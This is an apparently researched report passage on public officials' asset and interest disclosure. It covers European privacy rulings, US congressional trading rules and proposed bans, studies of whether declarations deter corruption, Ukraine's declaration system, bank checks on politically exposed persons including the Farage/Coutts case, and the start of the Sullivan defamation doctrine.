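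By contrast, the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, allowed online publication in *Wypych v. Poland* (2005). A local councillor had refused to declare his assets, lost his allowance, and complained that publishing the declaration online would make his family a target for criminals. The court rejected his complaint without a full hearing. It thought online publication made the duty useful, since few residents would otherwise see the declarations. It also accepted that he had to include property he owned jointly with his wife, because he could otherwise hide assets in her name. Polish law did keep home addresses and the location of property out of the published version, which partly addressed his fear.

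The Lithuanian case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, brought a much wider publication rule before the Court of Justice. Lithuania required the head of any body that received public funds to declare private interests to the national ethics commission, which put most of each declaration on its website. The declaration covered the filer's jobs and memberships, and any gifts over €150 or transactions over €3,000 from the past year. It also named the filer's spouse, cohabitee or partner, and any relatives or acquaintances who might give rise to a conflict of interest.

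A man identified as OT ran an environmental organisation that received public money, and he did not file a disclosure. In 2018 the commission found that he had broken the law. He argued that he held no public powers and that publication would invade his privacy and the privacy of everyone he had to name. A court in Vilnius asked the Court of Justice whether EU law permitted publishing the disclosures online.

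On 1 August 2022 the Court ruled that it did not, at least for the names of partners, relatives and acquaintances and for the list of transactions. It accepted that fighting corruption was a legitimate aim and that publication could help. But it thought readers could judge a conflict from the word "partner" and a description of the interest, such as a job with one of the director's suppliers, without the partner's name. A man who has to publish the name of his male partner also reveals his sexual orientation, and the Court held that even such indirect disclosure falls under the stricter rules EU law sets for sensitive data.

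If the published declaration leaves out a spouse's name, journalists cannot look the spouse up in the land register. Under the Court's reasoning, this is acceptable only if somebody else does the checking, which the commission can do because it still receives the full declaration. Lithuania had argued that the commission lacked the staff to examine every declaration, so public scrutiny had to fill the gap. The Court replied that a shortage of resources can't justify intruding on fundamental rights.

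The Court said that the public's interest in a declaration depends on the person's duties, rank and powers over public money, and on how serious corruption is in the country. Lithuania's rule gave none of these factors enough weight, since it treated the head of a small subsidised organisation much like someone who controlled a large budget. Under the judgment, a country could publish more about a minister than about OT, but the Court didn't say how much more.

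The two European courts' rulings conflict less than they appear to. Wypych held elected office and wanted to declare nothing, while OT's case was about which details of an unelected manager's declaration should be published online. The Court of Justice considered each kind of information separately. The American law of 2013 was cruder, keeping complete reports online for people at the top and removing them for everyone below.

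### Judges' finances and judges' homes

In 2022 Congress passed one law that increased disclosure by federal judges and another that protected their privacy. The first, the Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act, required judges to report their trades and ordered the courts to put judges' disclosure reports in a searchable online database. In 2013 Congress had refused to do the same with the reports of executive branch officials.

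In December 2022 Congress passed the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act, named after the 20-year-old son of Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey. In July 2020 a lawyer who had brought a case before her came to the family's home, shot Daniel dead and wounded his father. The Act lets federal judges have their home addresses and similar details removed from websites, and forbids data brokers to sell them.

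Both laws can work at once because they concern different facts, such as a judge's shares, which may affect a ruling, and her street address, which can't. Some entries are harder to handle because they may affect a ruling and also suggest where she lives, such as a rental property in her own town. Courts can still black out those parts of a report.

### Banning the trades instead

Disclosure leaves officials free to trade and relies on people who read the disclosures to object. Many members of Congress now think this isn't enough in their own case and have proposed banning members' trades. The political complaint is that members often learn market-moving information and that the STOCK Act's rules are easy to flout.

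The Stop Insider Trading Act passed the House on 22 July 2026 by 232 votes to 198. According to Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026), it would stop members, their spouses and dependent children from buying individual shares. They could keep shares they already owned, or sell them after giving the public seven to fourteen days' notice. The penalty for a violation would be $2,000 or 10% of the transaction, whichever was greater, plus any profit. A forbidden purchase of $1 million would cost at least $100,000, compared with the $200 fee for reporting it late.

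A ban on buying would spare readers from guessing whether a purchase followed a private briefing. It would do less about conflicts of interest, because members' existing shares would still give them a stake in the laws they write. The rival Restore Trust in Congress Act would have made members sell their individual shares within 90 days of taking office, but it never got a committee hearing, as Griffiths (2026) notes in *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back*. Democratic leaders wanted any ban to cover the president and vice president too. In 2025, a Senate committee approved a bill that covered both and banned ownership as well as trading, but the full Senate hasn't voted on it.

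House Republicans had added an unrelated voter photo ID requirement to their bill on lawmakers' stock trading. Senate Democrats blocked the bill on 30 September, when a motion to take it up got 53 of the 60 votes it needed, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026).

The sponsor, Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, brought the ban back after the November midterm elections, in which the Democrats won the House. Republican leaders pulled a planned vote on 1 December because some of their own members thought the bill too weak. They won a procedural vote the next day. On 4 December they unveiled a broader version that also covers the president, the vice president and the Supreme Court, as ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026) reports. It would forbid purchases like the president's Nvidia trades of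 early 2026, but the reported terms do not require him to sell shares he already holds.

The House was due to vote on the broader version the following week. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat expected to become speaker, promised his party would pass its own ban in January.

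## Do asset declarations reduce corruption?

Studies from India and Russia show that asset declarations can change who runs for office. It is harder to tell whether declarations make officials steal less, because corrupt officials hide what they take. Most researchers have therefore used indirect measures, such as a country's reputation for corruption, politicians' declared wealth or the profits they make on shares.

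### Four ways a declaration could work

A minister who takes a bribe must either list the money in his next declaration or file a false one, and the risk of exposure might deter him. If it doesn't, the declaration might help investigators catch him. According to Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2010), the Puerto Rican legislator Nicolas Nogueras had to resign as vice president of the senate because his filings didn't explain where he got $50,000 for the down payment on a second home. Voters could also use declarations to choose between candidates, and people with something to hide might decide not to run at all.

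Each of these effects needs its own kind of evidence. To show deterrence, researchers must measure theft itself, perhaps by auditing road contracts in districts that adopted declarations in different years. Conviction counts can't show it, because a good system should first raise the number of officials caught and later lower it. To show that voters use declarations, researchers need evidence that people who saw the information voted differently because of it. When candidates withdraw, the public gains only if those who leave are more corrupt than those who stay, since honest people may also dislike publishing their finances.

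### Comparing countries

Djankov and colleagues gathered the disclosure rules for members of parliament in 175 countries. The law required some disclosure in 109 of them and gave the public at least some access in 63. To test access in practice, the researchers tried to obtain the forms of the speaker and the first four members in alphabetical order. They succeeded in 55 countries, a few of which had only voluntary disclosure.

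"Disclosure by Politicians" (2010) compared countries' disclosure rules with their corruption scores from the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial rating service. The scores run from 0 to 6, with higher scores for cleaner countries. After allowing for income and democratic history, the paper found that countries where the public could get the forms scored about 0.3 points higher than the rest. Confidential disclosure to parliament or a government agency was not linked to higher scores. Countries that required any declaration scored nearly 0.5 points lower than countries that required none, and those with stronger bodies for checking the forms also scored lower.

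In these figures, checking declarations is associated with more corruption, probably because governments create declaration systems when they already have a corruption problem. Reverse causation could also explain the good result for public access, since politicians with little to hide lose less by publishing. Djankov and colleagues did not claim that disclosure had caused better government.

The corruption score is another weakness, because it records experts' impressions. A new disclosure law may impress the experts before any official behaves differently. Journalists may also use declarations to uncover scandals, making a country look more corrupt while corruption is falling.

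Countries had better corruption scores where the public could see what politicians owned and who paid them, but not where it could see only how much these things were worth. The American form names each company, so it provides the kind of detail that seemed to matter. But when the researchers also controlled for press freedom and fuel exports, the link with corruption weakened and held only among the more democratic countries.

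Comparing each country with its own past avoids some of these problems. In 2016 Gustavo Vargas and David Schlutz did this using World Bank data on disclosure laws, and found that countries' ratings for controlling corruption tended to improve in the years after they adopted such laws. But governments often pass disclosure laws together with other reforms, such as new courts or stricter rules on contracts, and the ratings are again based on perceptions.

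### Who stops running

India allows a cleaner test because its states vote in different years. From November 2003, after a Supreme Court ruling, every candidate for state or national office had to publish their assets and debts, along with those of their spouse and dependants. Eleven states had voted in the 18 months before the rule and eleven voted in the 18 months after it, on dates set without regard to disclosure. *Financial disclosure and political selection* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2019) uses this difference in timing to separate the effect of disclosure from general trends.

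When candidates first had to declare their assets, sitting legislators ran again as often as before. At the next election, the share who ran again fell by 13 percentage points, from about 75%. The delay makes sense, because it takes two declarations to show how much richer a politician became in office. Runners-up filed the same forms but had held no office to profit from, and they ran again as often as before, even where they had lost by less than 5% of the vote. If legislators had dropped out only because they disliked losing their privacy, some runners-up should have dropped out too, and the decline should have begun at the first election with declarations.

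The legislators who stood again also did better. Before disclosure, when a winner and runner-up met again, the previous winner was 5.7 percentage points less likely than the runner-up to be elected, but after disclosure he was 4.1 points more likely. New constituency boundaries, first used in 2008, might have driven some legislators out, but Fisman and colleagues found nearly the same drop in legislators standing again in the 606 constituencies whose boundaries had changed least.

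A second shock came on 8 November 2016, when the Indian government cancelled all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes and gave people 50 days to exchange or deposit them. About 90% of the old notes ended up in bank accounts, which made undeclared cash harder to hide. Of ten states at the same stage of the disclosure rules, five voted shortly before the announcement and five a few months after. The share of legislators standing again was about 12 percentage points lower in the later group. Runners-up were not discouraged from standing again, which suggests that the drop didn't come from a cash shortage making campaigns harder to pay for. But ten states is a small sample, and the cancellation disrupted much else.

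None of this measures corruption. A legislator who enriches himself for five years and retires before his second declaration counts as a departure, but the public has still lost the money. If many politicians had planned their careers this way, the share standing again should have stayed low, but it recovered at the following election. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the people most averse to disclosure had left for good, but call this reading only suggestive. Fisman (2018) also warned that politicians may get better at hiding their wealth as they grow used to the forms.

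In 2015 Russia extended its disclosure law to municipal deputies, whose elections also fall in different years. In *Indecent Disclosures*, Szakonyi (2022) compared candidates in 25,642 elections before and after the change. About 25% fewer incumbents sought re-election, and 10% fewer candidates had suspicious financial histories, such as owning a business that deals mainly in cash and may be evading tax. Unlike the Indian evidence, these results give some indication of who stayed away, but the "suspicious" category is rough because honest businesses, such as cafés, may also deal mainly in cash.

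The Russian effect was much stronger in regions with independent media and well-funded law enforcement. Officials there had reason to expect that someone would read their forms, and prosecutors brought hundreds of legal actions against municipal deputies for hiding assets or failing to explain a luxurious lifestyle. Most federal politicians escaped real scrutiny, so in practice the law was strictest for people with the least power. In India the effect was, if anything, slightly weaker in places with more newspaper readers, perhaps because voters there already knew more about their politicians. Szakonyi said that nobody yet had good enough measures to tell whether corruption itself had fallen in Russia.

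Voters respond to some of what declarations contain. In the field experiment *Do Informed Voters Make Better Choices?*, researchers gave slum dwellers in Delhi newspapers with report cards on candidates' backgrounds and legislators' performance, drawn from records that India's disclosure laws opened. Turnout rose, fewer people sold their votes for cash, and the better-performing legislators gained support. But as Fisman and colleagues point out, the voters did not react to candidates' wealth, criminal records or education. They also cite a survey experiment in the state of Bihar, where people disapproved of politicians who had grown rich in office but not of those who were already rich. So a declaration is most useful to voters when someone has compared it with the previous one.

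### Congressional trading before and after the STOCK Act

The STOCK Act's 45-day deadline for reporting trades allows a more direct test of deterrence. If members of Congress had been trading on private information, their profits should have fallen once the public could see their trades promptly.

Early research estimated that the shares senators bought between 1993 and 1998 beat the market by about 12% a year. Later work found that the average member's portfolio trailed the market, but a smaller group may have had an advantage. *Trading on Private Information* (Karadas 2019) found that between 2004 and 2010, the shares powerful Republicans bought outperformed the ones they sold by roughly 0.7% over one week, an annual rate of more than 35%. The gains disappeared after the STOCK Act.

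The STOCK Act may not be the reason senators stopped beating the market. Krishna's *Senators' Abnormal Gains Vanish After STOCK Act* reports that Ian Cherry, Amanda Rae Heitz and Candace Jens found senators had been earning as much as 8.8% a year above the market, and that these gains ended after the *60 Minutes* broadcast of November 2011, five months before the president signed the law. Embarrassment on national television could have been enough to end them, and because the law applied to every member at the same time, there is no unaffected group of members for comparison.

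Since then members have mostly been ordinary investors. *Capital in the Capitol* (Chen and Sacerdote, 2026) examined the trades of all members and their immediate families from 2012 to 2023, and found that their portfolios matched the market at best. Members tended to buy what analysts recommended, at times when small investors on social media were enthusiastic. *Relief Rally* (Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2020) found that senators had no special skill in the industries their committees oversee. The exception came after a briefing on COVID-19 on 24 January 2020, when the shares senators sold went on to trail the market by 9%. The shares they bought also trailed it, by 3%, so the briefing may have helped them choose what to sell but not what to buy.

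All these studies rely on what members report, so they miss concealed trades. They also don't measure what members gain by reporting late. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades*, a working paper from Boston College, identifies a group of members who consistently trade more profitably than their colleagues and argues that weak disclosure rules and lax enforcement help them. The flat late fee makes it cheap for a member to hide a trade until after an election.

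### Do the gains grow with power?

An average across more than 500 members can hide a few who do very well. *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill* (Wei and Zhou, 2025) matches each speaker, floor leader, whip and caucus chair with an ordinary member of the same party, chamber and gender and of similar age and length of service. Before promotion, the future leaders and their matches had similarly poor returns. After promotion, the leaders beat their matches by 47 percentage points a year.

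The details suggest that the leaders' gains came from their power. Leaders earned more when their party controlled their own chamber, while control of the White House mattered much less. Companies whose shares leaders sold were more likely to face investigations or hearings in the following months. Companies whose shares they bought won more federal contracts over the next year or two, including more contracts awarded without competition. Leaders may buy shares in companies they expect to benefit from spending bills they support, but Wei and Zhou think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since leaders invest in few companies and the government awards so many contracts. Leaders also did particularly well with companies that had donated to their campaigns or had headquarters in their home states, which suggests that executives were sharing news with them.

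Between the mid-1990s and 2021, only twenty leaders traded both before and after their promotion. Two or three very successful investors could account for much of the 47 points, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The result is compatible with Chen and Sacerdote's finding, because twenty people hardly affect the average for Congress and many of the leaders' trades came before the period that study covered. Wei and Zhou conclude that disclosure has not removed the leaders' advantage, and suggest banning members from owning individual shares or restricting leaders' trades much more tightly.

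*The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) used candidates' declarations to compare the wealth of election winners and runners-up in India. Winners' assets grew 3 to 5% a year faster, and the difference held in very close elections, where luck largely decided who won. The gap was due to ministers. In an earlier working paper, Fisman and colleagues estimated that ministers' assets grew 13 to 29 percentage points a year faster than those of losing candidates.

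Comparing winners with runners-up is much more informative than the figures newspapers usually print. BloombergQuint's *Do Indian Voters Mind Their Representatives Getting Rich In Office?* reports that state legislators' wealth rose by about 350% on average over a five-year term, against 17% for Indian households. But ambitious people who own businesses might have outpaced the average household without winning office, so it is better to compare winners with similar people who lost. The comparison still relies on politicians' own declarations, and if winners hide more than losers, the true gap is wider than the measured one.

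Both studies support the scaling principle in its simplest form, because officials with more power appear to gain more. The findings fit American law less well, since every member of Congress has the same disclosure duty, even though the Speaker, unlike a new member, can bring a bill to a vote. The trading ban that House Republicans revised in December 2026 would also treat the two alike.

### When disclosure makes things worse

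Disclosure could even encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, some participants guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely suggested a figure to them. Advisers whose pay depended on the guess being accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did.

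The people guessing discounted the advice after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they guessed less accurately and earned less. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested that advisers may inflate their figures because they expect listeners to discount them, and may also feel entitled to exaggerate after giving fair warning. A legislator who has declared his bank shares might likewise feel free to vote in the bank's favor.

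In later experiments, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people sometimes followed advice more readily after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, even though they trusted the advice less, because refusing would have looked like an accusation. This pressure to comply eased when they could decide in private or learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser. Voters choose in a secret ballot and usually hear about a minister's shares from a newspaper, so the pressure should hardly affect them.

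Sah and Loewenstein then let advisers decide whether to have a conflict of interest. When advisers knew they would have to disclose a conflict, most avoided it, and their advice improved. Their position is closer to that of the bridge-company finance director, who can sell her shares before she takes up her post. The danger of moral licence is greatest for officials who disclose an interest, keep it and go on deciding matters that affect it, as members of Congress may.

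### Checking, penalties and hidden assets

Most governments that require declarations do not systematically check them for irregularities. BusinessGhana's *Only 43% of Countries Disclose Public Officials Financial Assets, Says World Bank* reports that 78% of the countries in a World Bank database have a disclosure system but only 36% carry out such checks.

The usual way to catch false declarations is to compare them with official registers, but this has limits. In a reply to Szakonyi's article, one commenter asked how many crooked officials would register a car in their own name and then leave it off the form. He had seen agencies spend most of their time on such comparisons, and would rather their staff looked at how suspected officials live. Register checks mostly catch careless people, while a house that nobody could afford on a civil servant's salary is visible whoever owns it on paper.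 Hiding wealth behind relatives or shell companies is also expensive and risky, since the official must pay intermediaries and trust them not to keep the money. Szakonyi counts this as a deterrent, even when the declarations are false.

Ukraine is a test case for what happens when checks and penalties come and go. From 2016 its officials had to file detailed electronic declarations of their property, cars, jewellery and cash, which anyone could search online. In the first round, ministers and members of parliament reported large amounts of cash, often far more than their salaries could explain. Journalists and investigators could then compare later purchases against these declarations.

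In February 2019, Ukraine's Constitutional Court struck down the law against illicit enrichment, which had made it a crime for officials to have wealth they could not explain. Parliament brought the offence back in a new form later that year. In October 2020 the court struck down the crime of filing a false declaration, along with much of the anti-corruption agency's power to check the forms. The agency had been examining the declarations of some of the same judges. Officials still had to file, and the public could still read the declarations, but prosecutors had to drop their cases against officials accused of lying. Parliament restored the offence that December, at first with milder penalties.

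After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine let officials postpone their declarations and closed the public register, since addresses and family details could help the Russian army find officials. By 2023 this danger seemed smaller for officials far from the front, and voters were angry about corruption in military purchasing. In September parliament voted to make officials file again but keep the register closed for another year. More than 80,000 people signed a petition against the delay, President Zelensky vetoed the bill, and parliament passed a version that reopened the register while protecting people whose war work put them at risk. The public could search the register again from December 2023.

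No one can say how much corruption the Ukrainian system prevented, because the country was also creating an anti-corruption court, changing how it buys goods and fighting a war. But its officials evidently thought the declarations mattered, because they tried hard to keep them from the public.

Governments can also use checks on declarations to control officials. In *Corruption and Co-Optation in Autocracy*, Szakonyi (2025) examined the declarations of members of the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, and found that about a quarter had substantial hidden wealth. The study covered all 1,034 deputies who served between 2007 and 2021, according to Political Science Now. Deputies with hidden wealth did less work, missed more sessions and had shorter careers. Only the Kremlin could punish them for false declarations, and it could expose them whenever it chose, which gave it leverage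 over them and a reason to leave them in their seats.

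## Bank checks on politically exposed persons

A corrupt minister whose own government protects him still needs somewhere to keep the money, and he will often choose a bank abroad. International rules require banks to apply extra checks to politically exposed persons (PEPs), meaning people who hold or have held a prominent public function. The rules cover honest officials too, because the post triggers the checks whether or not the bank suspects the person.

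The standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. More than 200 countries and jurisdictions have committed to its rules. The FATF first required extra checks on foreign officials in 2003, and in 2012 it extended them to domestic officials and the heads of international organisations.

### Who counts

FATF's guidance for governments and banks, *Politically exposed persons (recommendations 12 and 22)* (2013), lists examples of politically exposed persons (PEPs), including heads of state, senior politicians, senior judges, military leaders, executives of state companies and important party officials. It excludes middle-ranking and junior staff. An American purchasing officer who chooses army boots would therefore not be a PEP, though he must file a confidential disclosure report.

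Whether a politically exposed person (PEP) is foreign or domestic depends on which country gave them the post, not on their nationality. The third category covers directors, deputy directors and board members of bodies such as the United Nations. *Recommendation 12*, an FATF rule also published by its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, requires banks to have a system for recognising foreign PEPs, get a senior manager's approval to have them as customers, take reasonable steps to establish where their money came from, and monitor their accounts more closely. Banks must also try to recognise PEPs in the other two categories, but the other three duties apply only if the relationship carries a higher risk.

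Banks must check foreign officials more strictly than domestic ones because corrupt officials tend to hide money abroad, and because a bank in Zurich may not know what a deputy minister in Lima earns. The strictness of the checks therefore depends on the risk of hidden money, which only partly matches an official's power. For example, banks abroad must check a minister more strictly than banks in her own country, even though she has far less power abroad.

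The same duties apply to family members and close associates. The FATF lets countries define both, because the relevant family may extend only to siblings in one culture but to cousins or a whole clan in another. Close associates can be business partners, prominent members of the same party, or lovers. Under the guidance, a bank should treat the infant son of another country's minister as a foreign PEP for as long as his parent is one.

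### A deputy minister and her brother

Suppose an engineer who has never held public office becomes a deputy transport minister in Britain. She and her brother, who owns a paving company, have used the same bank for twenty years. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), counts deputy ministers as politically exposed persons (PEPs) and siblings as family in its guidance for banks, *The treatment of politically exposed persons for anti-money laundering purposes* (2025).

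The bank first has to learn of her appointment, perhaps from the news, a government website or a commercial database of officials. It should then search its own records for her relatives, which is how it finds the brother. The FATF warns banks not to rely on asking customers whether they are PEPs, since many don't know the definition and others can lie.

Next, a manager with enough authority decides whether the bank should keep her as a customer. If she looks low risk, someone fairly junior may make this decision.

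The bank then establishes the source of her wealth (how she came to own everything she has) and the source of her funds (where the money in this account came from). For a low-risk customer, the FCA wants banks to use information they already hold, such as records of twenty years of salary payments, and to question her only if something doesn't fit. Staff can also compare the account with her public declaration of interests. Her brother would face harder questions if his wealth came from a government licence, or if he lived beyond any income the bank could trace.

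After that the bank watches both accounts more closely and reviews them, perhaps every two or three years if the risk is low and every year if it is high. If £200,000 arrived from a road contractor, staff would ask her why. If they suspected a bribe, they would have to report it to the authorities, and British law would forbid them to tip her off.

When a minister leaves office, the bank must continue the extra checks on her for at least 12 months, and may extend them only if it has recorded why she poses a higher risk. The extra checks on her brother end the day she leaves, so a contractor who waited a week could pay him with less chance of anyone noticing. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets no time limit, since a former minister may keep informal influence for years.

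### Scrutiny the customer may not know about

A bank can see far more than the readers of an official's disclosure report, including every payment its customer makes to a doctor, a church or a divorce lawyer, but only its own staff can look. The bank already had this access before the official took office. She loses more privacy afterwards because staff read her records more closely and ask about money she keeps elsewhere. Here, unlike in Devine's account, actual scrutiny matters more than the right to scrutinize.

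Officials know what is in the declarations they file and can correct them, but they may never learn that a bank has classified them as politically exposed persons (PEPs). Asking can count against them, because the FATF's list of warning signs includes a PEP inquiring about the bank's PEP policy. The list also includes a PEP seeming uncomfortable answering questions about their wealth, though an honest person who dislikes intrusion might behave in either way.

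The FATF calls the requirements "preventive (not criminal) in nature" and says they should not stigmatise anyone. But a bank can end its relationship with a customer without proving anything or getting approval from a court or ethics office, although in Britain the customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

Public disclosure can reduce the checks that banks make on politically exposed persons. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority treats strict disclosure duties, such as a register of interests, as a sign that such a person poses a lower risk.

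### Refusals, relatives and false matches

Under the FATF's standard and the FCA's guidance, banks should not turn people away merely because they are PEPs. Banks have a motive to do so, because they pay for the checks, may be fined if they miss something, and earn little from an ordinary current account.

*The treatment of Politically Exposed Persons* (Financial Conduct Authority, 2024) examined 15 firms that held about 60% of Britain's main current accounts. Their customers included 8,234 British PEPs and 10,989 of the PEPs' relatives and associates. In the year to June 2023, the firms refused or dropped 122 of these people over concerns about financial crime, equal to about 0.7% of the PEPs and 0.6% of the relatives and associates. One firm made roughly two-thirds of those decisions.

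All 15 firms said they never refused anyone simply for being a PEP, and the FCA found no such case in the 40 customer files it read. This is limited reassurance because the figures include people who lost an account for not supplying information that the bank may have wanted only because they were PEPs. The review also gives no refusal rate for ordinary customers for comparison. A few banks outside the 15 were taking on no PEPs while they repaired their controls.

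Some banks also checked too many people for too long. Seven of the 15 defined PEPs or their relatives and close associates more widely than the FCA expected. One counted board members of government-funded charities, and another routinely included grandparents, in-laws and cousins. Two would never remove the PEP label from a former head of government. One bank already knew enough about a long-standing customer's wealth and salary, but it contacted him repeatedly and then his employer.

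The databases produce false matches. The FATF points out that their publishers may define a PEP differently from the law, that elections and reshuffles quickly make the lists out of date, and that foreign names can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet. A shopkeeper who shares a name with a foreign general may have to prove that he is someone else, and the bank may miss the general if his name is spelled differently. The FATF advises governments to publish lists of posts instead of names. Many governments already have such a list because they know which posts require an asset declaration.

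### Farage and Coutts

Nigel Farage, a politician who campaigned for decades to take Britain out of the European Union, banked with Coutts, a private bank in the NatWest group. In April 2023 Coutts told him it would close his accounts, and he used data protection law to obtain its papers about him. Minutes of a November 2022 meeting, printed in The Spectator's *Revealed*, recorded that he faced no criminal charge or regulatory censure. *Amid Farage Bank Account Furor, Britain Changes Tune on De-Risking*, published by ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, reports that the papers also showed staff thought serving him conflicted with the bank's "position as an inclusive organization". NatWest's chief executive had discussed his affairs with a journalist, and according to The Independent the heads of both banks left amid the uproar.

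NatWest, which owns Coutts, hired the law firm Travers Smith to investigate the decision to close Nigel Farage's accounts. Travers Smith (2023) concluded that the decision was mainly commercial, because Coutts was losing money on Farage and would lose more once he paid off his mortgage. It thought it highly probable that Coutts would have kept him if he had been profitable. But his case had gone to the committee that reviewed it because press reports raised concern about the bank's reputation, and the committee also considered how his statements on race, migration and the environment might affect that reputation. The FATF asks supervisors to make sure that banks don't confuse a threat to their reputation with a risk of money laundering.

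Farage's label as a politically exposed person (PEP) made him less profitable to Coutts because closer monitoring costs money. He had left the European Parliament in January 2020, and Travers Smith found that Coutts was wrong to keep the label in May 2022. The firm concluded that this hadn't affected the outcome, since without the label Coutts would have rated him high risk and spent about as much on monitoring him. ACAMS, however, reports that Coutts classed him as a "lower risk" PEP. Travers Smith saw far more of the evidence, but its conclusion depends on a hypothetical rating.

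Coutts also gave him no adequate reason. Staff had mistakenly used the bank's letter for financial crime cases, which contains no explanation. The correct template would have included one. Travers Smith thought the omission might have broken the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly.

### Britain's lighter rule for its own politicians

Members of parliament had complained for years about banks' questions to them and their families. A law-firm note on JD Supra links those complaints to two provisions of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, one requiring the Treasury to change the rules and the other requiring the FCA to review how banks behaved. The Act became law on 29 June 2023, the day Farage announced that his bank was closing his accounts. Legislators had therefore decided to lighten the checks on people like themselves before his case became a scandal.

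Since 10 January 2024, British banks have had to assume by default that a domestic PEP poses a lower risk than a foreign one, and to check that person less unless they find other signs of risk. The argument for this is that Britain's free press, independent courts and public registers make large-scale corruption harder to hide. The FATF, however, warns countries not to assume that domestic officials are always the lower risk. British law is still stricter than the FATF's minimum in one respect, because it requires a manager's approval and a check on wealth even for a low-risk minister, whom the FATF would let the bank treat like any other customer.

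The FCA's 2025 guidance defines politically exposed persons narrowly. It normally includes only the top two ranks of the civil service and, among judges, only those of the Supreme Court. It leaves out British local government. Some respondents to the consultation asked about adding mayors or lower-ranking civil servants responsible for procurement, but the FCA declined. Among the people covered, a member of parliament without a ministerial job counts as lower risk, while influence over large contracts or scarce licences points to higher risk. These distinctions follow the scaling principle more closely than the single American form for all public filers.

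### The European Union and the United States

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies from 10 July 2027. According to the text on Better Regulation, a legal information service, it requires senior approval, a check on the source of wealth and closer monitoring for PEPs, even for a single transaction without an account. It doesn't treat domestic officials as lower risk by default. Siblings count as family only for the highest posts, such as ministers and their deputies, so a deputy minister's brother would be covered but an ordinary legislator's brother would not. The regulation also covers the heads of local authorities with at least 50,000 inhabitants, whom British banks need not treat as PEPs. By the same date, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority must issue guidelines on who counts as a close associate.

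In a joint statement in August 2020, American regulators confirmed that they use the term "politically exposed person" (PEP) only for foreign officials and their family and close associates. An American deputy secretary of transportation is therefore not a PEP at a bank in Washington, but would be a foreign PEP at a bank in London. The regulators don't require banks to take special steps for every PEP. The strictest requirement comes from the Patriot Act of 2001, under which banks must look more closely at private banking accounts of at least $1 million held by or for senior foreign political figures.

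The American dispute is instead about banks that drop customers for their opinions or line of business. In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reported that policies at nine large banks may have restricted services on these grounds, according to IBTimes UK's *Top US Banks Had Policies That Could Restrict Customers* (2026). Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) describes experts who saw political motives in the report.

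American banks may explain why they close an account, as long as they don't reveal that they have reported the customer for suspicious activity. Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that they should have to. But if every other customer got a reason, a money launderer who got none would know that the bank had reported him.

### Do the checks catch corrupt money?

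Most of the published evidence is about failures. The FATF examined corruption cases and supervisors' reports and found that in many cases the bank knew within a year that its customer was a PEP but didn't apply the right checks. In those cases, better databases would not have helped.

In 2004 a Senate subcommittee reported that Riggs Bank in Washington had accepted nearly $13 million in cash between 2000 and 2002 into accounts that the president of Equatorial Guinea and his wife controlled. The bank knew who they were and valued their business, which is the kind of incentive the FATF's rule had to overcome. The deposits came before the rule was compulsory, so they aren't evidence of how well it works.

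The FATF also found that some banks excused unexplained wealth, a warning sign, because officials in some countries are expected to be rich. In other cases, corrupt officials had gained control of the bank itself. Staff may also fear retaliation if they report a powerful customer.

The British review found weak checks as well as the excessive ones. One firm relied only on its internal systems to establish where two high-risk customers' money had come from. At another firm, four of the eight files the FCA read lacked adequate evidence of this.

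These failures can't show how often the checks succeed. Banks' reports of suspicious activity are confidential, and a minister who decides not to open an account in London leaves no record there. One useful test would be to count how many officials convicted of corruption had been reported by their banks before the police became involved. The FCA could have asked the 15 firms it reviewed for a simpler figure, the number of suspicious activity reports they had made about their 8,234 British PEPs, but its published review doesn't include that number.

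## Public figures in American defamation and privacy law

American defamation and privacy law both give public officials and famous people less protection than others against what the press publishes, though for different reasons. Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation, while privacy law lets them sue over other wrongs, including the publication of true but intimate facts.

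### Sullivan and actual malice

On 29 March 1960 a committee supporting Martin Luther King Jr. paid $4,800 for a full-page advertisement in the New York Times, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *The New York Times v. Sullivan*. It accused Southern officials of a "wave of terror" against civil rights protesters, but it got some facts wrong, such as saying King had been arrested seven times instead of four. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued for libel, although the advertisement never named him. Under Alabama law the newspaper could avoid liability only by proving the advertisement true in every detail, and a jury awarded Sullivan $500,000. Alabama officials had eleven libel suits pending against the paper, seeking $5.6 million in all.

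In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public official can win damages for a false statement about his official conduct only if he proves actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He must prove this with "convincing clarity", a higher standard than the usual civil one of more likely than not. The term "actual malice" is misleading, because spite is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Court later explained that a reckless publisher is one who actually had serious doubts about the story. Articles in the Times's own files contradicted the advertisement, but nobody had checked them, and the justices considered that careless at most.

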